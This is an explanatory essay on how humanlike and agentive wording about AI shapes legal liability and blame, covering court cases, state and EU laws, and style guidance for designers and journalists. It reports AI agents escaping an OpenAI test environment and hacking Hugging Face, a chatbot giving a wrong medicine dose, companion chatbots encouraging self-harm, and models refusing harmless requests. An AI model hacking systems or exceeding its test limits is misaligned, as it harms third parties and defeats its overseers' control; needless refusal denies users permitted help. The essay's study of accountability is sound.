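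Treating an AI system as an employee may also give the company a defence. Employers are generally not liable when staff do something unconnected with their work, and "went rogue" is a fair description of such cases. This defence wouldn't help Larkfield, because its chatbot's whole job was to answer customers' questions, but it might help a company whose agents broke into another firm's computers. Goedecke compared OpenAI's agents to overenthusiastic interns. If interns had hacked Hugging Face to finish an assigned task, lawyers could dispute whether the hacking was part of their job.

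### The airline and its chatbot

The best-known case about a chatbot's mistake followed neither route. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the reply, customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a page linked in the reply ruled this out. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

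Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The argument was odd because companies are usually liable for what their representatives tell customers. Air Canada would probably still have lost if the tribunal had treated the chatbot like the airline's staff.

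Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called this "remarkable" and wrote that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

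A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would fit the Larkfield case well. The daughter had no more reason than Moffatt to distrust one part of a company's website, and it wouldn't matter whether the wrong figure came from Mia or a printed leaflet.

Air Canada did try to avoid paying for the chatbot's answer, but the phrase "separate legal entity", which made this the standard example of a company blaming its AI system, was the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument. Press reports later attributed the words to the airline itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, quotes one such report, from the BBC.

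### Closing off the excuse

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill, by Assembly member Maggy Krell, it knew of no defendant who had ever won with that argument, so the law was a precaution. The law doesn't make a company liable for anything new, and victims still have to prove every part of their case.

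Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained. The final text still allows defendants to present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of "any other person or entity".

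A company still has several possible defenses. Larkfield couldn't tell a California court that Mia acted alone, but it could argue that no reasonable pharmacy would have foreseen such a reply. That argument is close to the first, though Larkfield would have to support it with evidence about its testing. It could also blame the software firm or the daughter.

Krell's wording is a small example of how someone can describe an AI system as causing harm without excusing the company. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from Krell's office, Krell warned that "AI has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" while announcing a law to stop companies from using the defense that the AI did it.

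Other legislators want to prevent AI systems from ever becoming legal persons. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or both. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such bills. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood for AI, according to the summary in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026), though in June The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the bill as pending.

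In March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Cody Maynard, who filed legislation on the subject in Oklahoma, said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would also declare AI systems "nonsentient".

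Keeping humans accountable for harm is one of the main motives for these bills, along with religious belief and child safety. They change little for victims today, since AI systems already can't be sued. They would matter more if a legislature or court later considered recognising AI systems as persons. With that recognition, a company might give risky work to a system that was legally responsible for any harm but had no money to compensate victims.

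The Regulatory Review objects that such laws are premature and settle the question of personhood permanently. A legislature can repeal them, however. The objection has more force against bills like Ohio's, which mix the question of legal personhood with the question of whether machines can be conscious. A business corporation is a legal person although nobody thinks it has feelings, so a state can deny AI systems personhood, and keep companies liable, without ruling on consciousness.

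### Whose intention?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Trump administration began to stress that existing law covers AI systems. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, gave the clearest statement of this position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson described humanlike language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused. Ferguson said that when a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

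Ferguson's comparison works best when somebody gave the instruction, but nobody is known to have told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Calling a system a tool also doesn't settle which human should be held responsible for what it does. In *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, Bolt (2026) summarises Ferguson as holding "human operators" accountable, which could mean the developer, the deployer or an ordinary user.

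Toolmakers are seldom liable for what people do with their tools, and an earlier case shows how this idea can protect an AI developer. In 2024 the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. Zweifel-Keegan recounts the argument that the agency was stretching its powers by punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool because other people might use it to deceive. By the end of 2025, when Ferguson was chair, the FTC had cancelled the order against Rytr.

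Consumer protection law generally doesn't require proof that a company meant to do harm, but criminal law often does. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally" gets into a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on rogue AI that AI agents don't act independently of their creators, but that the hacking laws are poorly suited to holding anyone liable for what the agents do.

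If nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone with the necessary intent. The agents' logs contain passages that read like intentions, but a court cannot convict the agents or attribute those intentions to an employee who knew nothing about them. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), an account of a Bloomberg report, quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston. He fears that an agent might do something criminal by human standards "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His warning seems too broad for civil claims, since a victim could still sue OpenAI for testing its models carelessly.

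Members of Congress have proposed two ways to fill the gap, and neither requires proof of what an agent intended. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they had not reasonably restricted their models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make even careful developers liable for the harm, so a company could not avoid liability by saying that its agent had acted alone.

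### When marketing decides who is liable

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, marketing language can affect who is liable for harm. The law covers software that processes personal data to help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

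The rules on fault apply only to claims of unlawful discrimination. If a landlord's screening software turned away applicants because of their race, a court would divide the fault between the landlord, as deployer, and the developer according to how much each was to blame. The court would assign no fault to the software, and its use would not excuse either company. The court also could not assign part of the liability to the rejected applicant unless existing law already allows it.

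The developer is liable only if the landlord used the software in a way that the developer had "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Advertising the software as a tireless AI letting agent that chooses the best tenants would therefore help to make the developer liable, while advertising it as a program that sorts application forms might not. The law also exempts software, such as a chatbot, that only answers questions or makes recommendations, if nobody marketed or intended it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid that use.

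Colorado also voids any contract between a developer and a deployer that makes one cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts, unless the deployer used the software in a way the developer had not intended or marketed and the developer had supplied the required documentation. Elsewhere, a large developer may be able to use contracts to make its customers cover its liability, regardless of how a jury divides the fault between them.

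Product liability claims are about to become much easier for victims in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. It classes software as a product and developers of AI systems as manufacturers, who are liable for defects even if they were not careless. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). That exception could matter for chatbots, which companies update often.

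In European law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, whatever a particular customer expected. Courts must take account of the product's "presentation" when they apply this test. Presenting a chatbot as a nurse encourages the public to expect safer medical answers than presenting it as a search box would. Crolic and colleagues found that a persona raises customers' expectations, and those expectations could help a court decide whether the product was defective.

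A disclaimer would not protect Larkfield from liability. Under the directive's recitals, which explain how to read its binding articles, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Another recital covers the rogue agent, since a manufacturer whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm that the behaviour causes. Manufacturers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but that is harder to prove than that the company's own engineers were surprised.

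The directive also affects deployers who put their own brand on someone else's software, because anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by adding their name or trademark counts as one. If Larkfield sold its supplier's chatbot service to the public as "Mia by Larkfield", the father could argue that the pharmacy was liable as a manufacturer, along with the firm that wrote the software, whose role the branding hides from customers.

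The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data that people don't use for work. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money, or PocketOS, which lost business records. Larkfield might also argue that a wrong dose is merely bad information, like a misprint in an e-book, and that information is not a product. The father would reply that the software malfunctioned. Courts will have to decide which description fits a chatbot, whose function is to produce information.

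### Personas and names in court

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia argued that the company had designed its chatbot characters to seem like real people, and that some had presented themselves as therapists. The company runs Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. Garcia sued in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*.

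In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to rule that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the US Constitution. In January 2026 the parties, including Google, a co-defendant, told the court they had agreed to settle. No jury decided whether a lifelike persona is a defect, so the case shows only that a judge thought the argument good enough to proceed.

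Legislators have since begun to regulate personas directly. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that bans chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" with users under 18, including suggestions that the chatbot is real. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general can sue the developer, and that penalties may include damages or shutting the chatbot down. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

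A product's name can cause legal trouble even if it doesn't make the product sound like a person. Tesla called its driver-assistance system Autopilot, although a human has to supervise it constantly. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash that killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a dropped phone. The plaintiffs argued that the name and Tesla's publicity encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, while Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot was on the accelerator.

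The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla owed about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The jury also heard evidence about the system's design, so nobody can say how much of the award was due to the name. In 2023, a Los Angeles jury cleared Tesla over another crash, and some jurors said afterwards that the company's warnings had been clear.

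California's Department of Motor Vehicles didn't need a crash to act against Tesla over its product names. In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's finding that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. It dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. Tesla sued the same month to reverse the finding. This is the most direct legal penalty for a name in any of these cases, and Tesla faced it for making a machine sound more independent than it was.

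### Where wording can still help a company

None of these laws controls how jurors picture the events. Jurors may have to decide whether a company took reasonable care, whether it could have foreseen the harm and how much of the fault belongs to the user. A defence lawyer in California can't argue that the AI system acted autonomously, but a witness can still describe how unpredictably "it" behaved. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors shifted the machine's share of fault to users and victims, and a rule against AI personhood wouldn't prevent that. A plaintiff can also use a company's language against it, and one suing Larkfield would surely show the jury the advertisement that introduced its virtual nurse.

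Many disputes never reach a jury. In settlement talks, both sides estimate what a jury might do and how much bad publicity a trial would bring, so press coverage can affect the amount paid even where the law is clear. A company may feel less pressure to pay if it expects headlines about a rogue chatbot rather than untested software. It may feel more pressure if the transcripts show a persona professing love to a child. The Garcia settlement doesn't show which effect is larger, because the parties did not publish its terms.

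Public pressure also influences which cases officials pursue. The FTC didn't need a new law to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, but it acted only after the Hugging Face attack became a political issue. Dramatic accounts of agents with plans of their own probably helped make it one. If so, the language that critics expected to protect the companies also drew regulators' attention to them.

The wording of statutes may matter most because it lasts longest. A hacking law that depends on a person's intention leaves a gap when software breaks in by a route nobody chose. A ban on what "an AI system" may do has the same weakness unless it also specifies which company is liable for violations. New York's law uses agentive framing to describe what a chatbot must not suggest to a child, but it makes the developer the defendant. California's law describes AI as able to cause harm "autonomously" but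 bars companies from using that autonomy as a defense.

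## What should designers, employers and journalists do?

Companies, newsrooms and policy groups offer plenty of advice on naming AI systems and writing about them. Most of it assumes that personifying language misleads people, but its authors have rarely checked whether following the advice changes whom people blame. Earlier experiments give only indirect evidence:

| Advice | Closest experiment | What it shows about blame |
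|---|---|---|
| Remove "I" from a chatbot's replies | Cohn and colleagues compared "I" with "the system" | Nothing, as they measured trust, accuracy and risk |
| Drop the persona | Joo compared Tay with an unnamed program | Less blame on the AI system, no reliable change for the company |
| Avoid personifying verbs in articles | Hou and colleagues varied what people read before judging other cases | Probably no large effect |
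| Present the company as the doer | Petersen and Almor varied the grammar of the Dr. A.I. story | Unclear, as the average ratings hardly differed |
| Name a person to answer for each AI agent | Wiles and colleagues varied the agent's title, not who answered for it | Nothing |

### Changing what a chatbot writes

For designers, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, list 28 ways to make a chatbot's replies seem less human. They began with nine from earlier research, then asked 350 people in the United States to read replies from language models and rewrite them. Fifteen of the 28 came only from these participants. Some of the edits also removed something useful:

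| Change | Original reply | Rewritten reply | What the edit loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove references to itself | "I am Claude, an AI language model" | "This is an AI language model" | The product's name, and so a clue to who made it |
| Remove comments on its own abilities | "I am not designed to diagnose" | Deleted | A warning |
| Remove uncertainty | "Maybe corgi? Probably Chihuahua", then a third guess | A statement that all three breeds are popular pets | Any sign that the answer is a guess |

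A designer can avoid the first two losses without using "I". "This is Claude, made by Anthropic" gives users more information about who is responsible than the original wording did, and "This chatbot can't diagnose illness" keeps the warning.

Other edits failed. One participant edited a reply about having been a teenager between 2008 and 2012 so that it described "a young AI", which still implies that the AI had a childhood. Two others edited a reply that began "I can't be benevolent and dictator". One replaced "I can't" with "An AI chatbot cannot", which makes the sentence about chatbots, and the other replaced it with "It is impossible to", which makes it about dictators. Even a simple rule such as "remove the pronoun" can therefore change what a reply means.

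Participants also removed apologies, which they associated with customer service scripts. If Larkfield deleted Mia's apology, the newspaper could no longer report that "she" had apologised, but the daughter would get no apology. Larkfield could instead apologise to the daughter in its own name and give her a pharmacist's phone number.

The last item on the list is to correct errors, because participants thought mistakes made a reply seem human. That change would have helped the Larkfield family more than the other 27.

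Cheng and colleagues did not test how well the changes work. They found 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's replies, but only five of those tested whether the changes made the system seem less human. Making a system seem less human also may not change who is blamed. In Joo's study, people thought the unnamed program had less of a mind than Tay, but they blamed the companies behind the two about equally.

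### Who is refusing?

Rewording an AI system's message to name the company seems more likely to help accountability. In *On AI Anthropomorphism*, a debate between the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Michael Muller, Shneiderman objects to GPT-4's refusal, "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." He would have it say instead that "GPT-4 has been designed by OpenAI so that it does not respond" to such requests. This would make clear who was responsible and avoid a pronoun he considers deceptive.

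Muller is less willing to draw a sharp line between people and machines. The debate includes old stories about created beings with some awareness or agency, such as the golem and Mary Shelley's creature. But a company can say who made its chatbot without settling what kind of thing a chatbot is.

The word "designed" makes Shneiderman's sentence inaccurate in some cases. Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests that their developers wanted them to answer, and nobody designed those refusals. "GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI, did not answer this request" would be true whether or not OpenAI intended the refusal. But it is colder than an apology, which may matter to someone who asked for help in distress.

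Developers' own rules deal more with false claims than with pronouns. Cheng and colleagues quote rules that DeepMind researchers wrote in 2022, under which a chatbot should not claim to have feelings or opinions, or pretend to have a body or a life history. Anthropic gives its Claude models a human first name, but its constitution for them, published in January 2026, calls Claude "it" and explains that the pronoun is not meant to imply that Claude is a mere object.

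### Would one rule suit every country?

Banning chatbots from falsely claiming human traits may do little to stop people from seeing them as humanlike. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries spent about four minutes chatting with a chatbot about everyday topics such as food. Its instructions barred it from posing as a human or claiming human characteristics. Even so, about 68 per cent found it at least somewhat humanlike, and 75 per cent rated it as at least somewhat conscious.

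Participants gave different reasons when they could use their own words. They wrote about how well the conversation flowed (32 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (23 per cent). Fewer than 1 in 200 mentioned consciousness. A designer who removed every claim to feelings would leave these conversational features in place.

The second experiment varied the design for 2,400 people in six countries. The more humanlike versions had one or both of these sets of features:

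- A local equivalent of the name Alex, a human emoji, informal language, and replies that varied in length and speed.
- Warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions.

People rated the version with both sets about 0.4 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. They also sent it more messages but did not trust it more. In a game with real rewards, where they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, they gave both versions about the same amount.

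The averages concealed differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design increased people's reported trust in the chatbot and made them more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with a name and an informal style, but without the extra warmth, had the opposite effects. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that governments should adapt their rules to local culture and to how people use the system instead of imposing blanket restrictions.

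Their results give good reason to doubt that a name has the same effect everywhere, but they are too uncertain to support different rules for Brazil and Japan. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory. They compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. About five of those would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere.

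The researchers did not report on blame, and a chat about food differs greatly from a question about painkillers. A regulator might still restrict personas on medical sites while allowing them elsewhere. Requiring every chatbot to state which company runs it would be easier to apply worldwide, because the rule's value doesn't depend on how people in each country react to a name.

### Someone to answer for each agent

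Both supporters and critics of "AI employees" want employers to name a person who is responsible for each agent, but this could create a scapegoat. If Larkfield made a pharmacist responsible for the chatbot but did not let the pharmacist block questions about doses, the pharmacist would become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system that other people control.

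The person overseeing an AI agent needs the power to limit its tasks or switch it off, and enough time to check its work. The employer also needs to record who made the other important choices. If the agent is invoice software called Kevin, "Kevin made a mistake" would then become "The invoice software recommended paying a fraudulent bill. The accounts manager approved it, and the finance director had set the limit for payments without a second check." The firm could then fix the software, the manager's checks and the payment limit.

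A review standard should specify what the reviewer must check. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, requires a journalist to review everything AI produces for its newsroom, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). That identifies who checks the work, but a tired editor can review a page and miss its errors, as many managers did in the experiment with ALEX-3.

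Larkfield's standard could require a pharmacist to compare every dose in a weekly sample of chats with the medicine's official leaflet, and to suspend the chatbot if any dose is unsafe. Like the researchers, the company could plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch. This would measure whether a change of title affects checking at Larkfield, which is more useful than guessing from other firms' results.

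### Advice for newsrooms

The AP Stylebook, which many other newsrooms follow, added a chapter on covering AI in August 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Under this guidance, journalists should not attribute human characteristics to AI systems or use gendered pronouns for them (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). They should also explain who makes money from a system, and check a company's claims about the power of its technology before quoting them.

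The advice about money probably improves accountability more than the advice about pronouns. A reporter could follow the pronoun advice by changing "Mia has since apologised" to "it has since apologised", but readers would still not learn whether anyone at Larkfield had apologised.

In PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules*, Mignon Fogarty, the language commentator known as Grammar Girl, explains AP's approach with the instruction "Don't give it a human name". Reporters can follow that when they choose the name themselves. But when a company has already called its product Mia or Claude, leaving out the name would make it harder for customers to recognise the product. "Larkfield's chatbot, which the company calls Mia" gives readers the name and shows who chose it.

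AP expanded its Stylebook chapter on artificial intelligence in May 2026. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that AP now defines AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution, and asks journalists to explain what each one is used for. The definition accepts agentive framing by describing the agent as acting, but it also prompts reporters to ask whom the agent was acting for.

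In September, after a run of incidents with AI agents, AP warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It told them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. In *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, an advice column for Columbia Journalism Review, Anika Collier Navaroli quotes the warning and adds that reporters make matters worse when they borrow the humanlike language companies use about AI. She suggests consulting computer scientists and reading critics such as Emily Bender.

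Navaroli compares the agents to a child who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering how the password had worked on an earlier holiday. Nobody would say the child had "escaped containment". The comparison makes the language less dramatic, but it still personifies the software by likening it to a motivated child. Journalists who want to know why an agent did something should consult both the critics and the researchers who study its logs.

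Some people support plain wording for reasons other than blame. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a November 2026 opinion piece for the newspaper trade, Davis argues that human terms can make AI seem more threatening than it is.

### A vocabulary without people in it

The most detailed list of replacements comes from Inie, Zukerman and Bender, in *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (2026). Glessmer, in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’*, summarises their suggestions, which include:

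| Common wording | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation |
| Speech recognition | Automatic transcription |
| The model shows bias | The model reflects bias |
| The model consumes data | Data is used in setting model weights |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |

Inie, Zukerman and Bender want writers to present people as the doers, or at least to choose verbs that make the machine sound less independent. But only the last of the replacements mentions people without adding a machine as a doer, and those people are users. In the Larkfield case, it would produce "A customer used a chatbot to look up a painkiller dose". That sentence avoids personifying language, but it makes the daughter the doer and leaves out Larkfield. The line about data mentions nobody, although some company collected the data and trained the model.

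In an article for a general audience, Bender and Inie suggest a more useful test, which asks who is using the model and what they are using it to do. Larkfield was using the chatbot to answer customers' questions without paying a pharmacist to do it. The test therefore points to Larkfield, the deployer, but only if the writer remembers that a company can also be a user.

### Rewriting a headline

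The same problem appears in headlines. Suppose an editor has to improve "Rogue AI agents hack Hugging Face", an invented headline about the agents that got out of OpenAI's test environment:

| Headline | Does it name OpenAI? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI agents hack Hugging Face | No | Suggests that nobody could have controlled the agents |
| Hugging Face hacked during AI test | No | Could suggest that Hugging Face ran the test |
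| OpenAI hacks Hugging Face | Yes | Suggests that OpenAI's staff meant to do it |
| OpenAI fails to contain AI agents that hacked Hugging Face | Yes | Takes up more space |

The second headline fully complies with AP's rule. It gives the AI system no human traits or pronoun, and the system is no longer the subject. But it helps OpenAI even more than the original headline does, because it mentions neither the agents nor the company and may lead readers to blame the victim. Removing the AI system from the sentence helps accountability only if the company replaces it.

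"OpenAI hacks Hugging Face" overcorrects. Navaroli's column uses a similar phrase, "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face", which is short and puts the company first but could describe a deliberate attack. The last headline is the most accurate because it attributes the hacking to the agents and adds what the company did wrong.

An editor can't always write such a headline on the first day, when nobody knows whether the company was careless. "OpenAI's AI agents hack Hugging Face" would be safe at that stage. Naming one company can also mislead when several were involved. In the PocketOS case, a headline that named only Anthropic, the most famous of the four companies, would have left out the part the other three played. The opening paragraphs have room to name all four.

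It is uncertain whether naming the company would change readers' judgments. The articles that Hou and colleagues edited provide some indirect evidence. Their plain text on recommendation systems sometimes described what companies do, as in "companies use them to strongly influence what you buy". A matching passage on language models named no company. If naming companies strongly affected how responsible people held developers, the rewording should have mattered more for recommendation systems. The evidence slightly favoured no difference between the two types of system (Bayes factor 3.14).

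That test is weak because the articles named companies in general and participants then judged unrelated cases. But naming OpenAI in a headline is worthwhile even if it doesn't affect blame, because readers learn whose product was involved, and customers and regulators know whom to ask for an explanation.

### Wording a law

Naming a company in legislation can determine who has a legal duty. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, recommends that laws describe systems with verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and use "decide" only for a person or institution whose act has legal or practical effects. Laws should also specify which company sets a system's purpose and thresholds, and which one decides how to use the results.

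Brookings objects to the phrase "AI verifies identity". A better law would name the contractor that runs the face-matching software, the developer that trained it, the data used for training and how close a match has to be. If the software then mistakes one person for another, the victim can find out who set that threshold. Similarly, an agency that buys software to "see an apple" has no clear way to test the product and reject a bad one unless it specifies the lighting and the acceptable error rate.

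Reserving the word "decide" for humans could create a loophole. A company that lets software reject applicants automatically might argue that nobody "decided" anything, so a law on decisions doesn't apply. A legislature could prevent this by stating that a company makes the decision whenever it lets the software's output take effect without human review.

Brookings also wants policymakers to ask whether a humanlike design is necessary, especially in mental health, employment, education and public benefits. It argues that voices and named personas can increase trust. The trust game in the six-country experiment gives some reason to doubt this for casual conversation, but nobody in that experiment was seeking medical or financial help. Misplaced trust would do the most damage in the areas Brookings lists.

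### What plain wording costs

Plain wording often produces awkward sentences. Bender and Inie admit that rephrasing takes effort and may feel strange at first, but they expect people to get used to it, because people learn ways of speaking from each other. The term "probabilistic automation" is still far from familiar. In the earlier study of product descriptions by Inie and colleagues, some participants didn't realise that similar wording referred to AI. A newspaper that used the term when reporting an accident would have to explain it or risk hiding AI's involvement.

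A more serious problem is that plain wording can be less accurate. "The students used ChatGPT" is true because the students chose to use it for their work. But "OpenAI used agents to hack Hugging Face" is false, since nobody is known to have wanted the hack. Tool language suits software that does what somebody asked for. When software acts in a way that nobody chose, verbs such as "tried to" and "worked around" remain useful shorthand.

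Freire and colleagues suggest a compromise, the term "agentic tool", for a system that can pursue specified goals with some independence while people set its objectives, limits and operating conditions. The term doesn't imply that the system has human intentions or moral responsibility. It describes OpenAI's agents better than "tool" or "rogue" does, but "agentic" is jargon. The phrase also doesn't identify who set the limits, so a writer would still have to add "OpenAI's".

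Rules about humanlike language can also insult people. DeVrio and colleagues point out that all language is fundamentally human, and that attempts to mark some of it as belonging to machines can dehumanise the people who write that way. The list from Cheng and colleagues includes making text sound more mechanical, for instance by replacing "I'm ready!" with "Prepared for input." People whose writing is stiff or terse might reasonably object to a style guide that treats their style as natural for a machine. A requirement to name the company avoids this problem, because nobody has to decide which words sound human.
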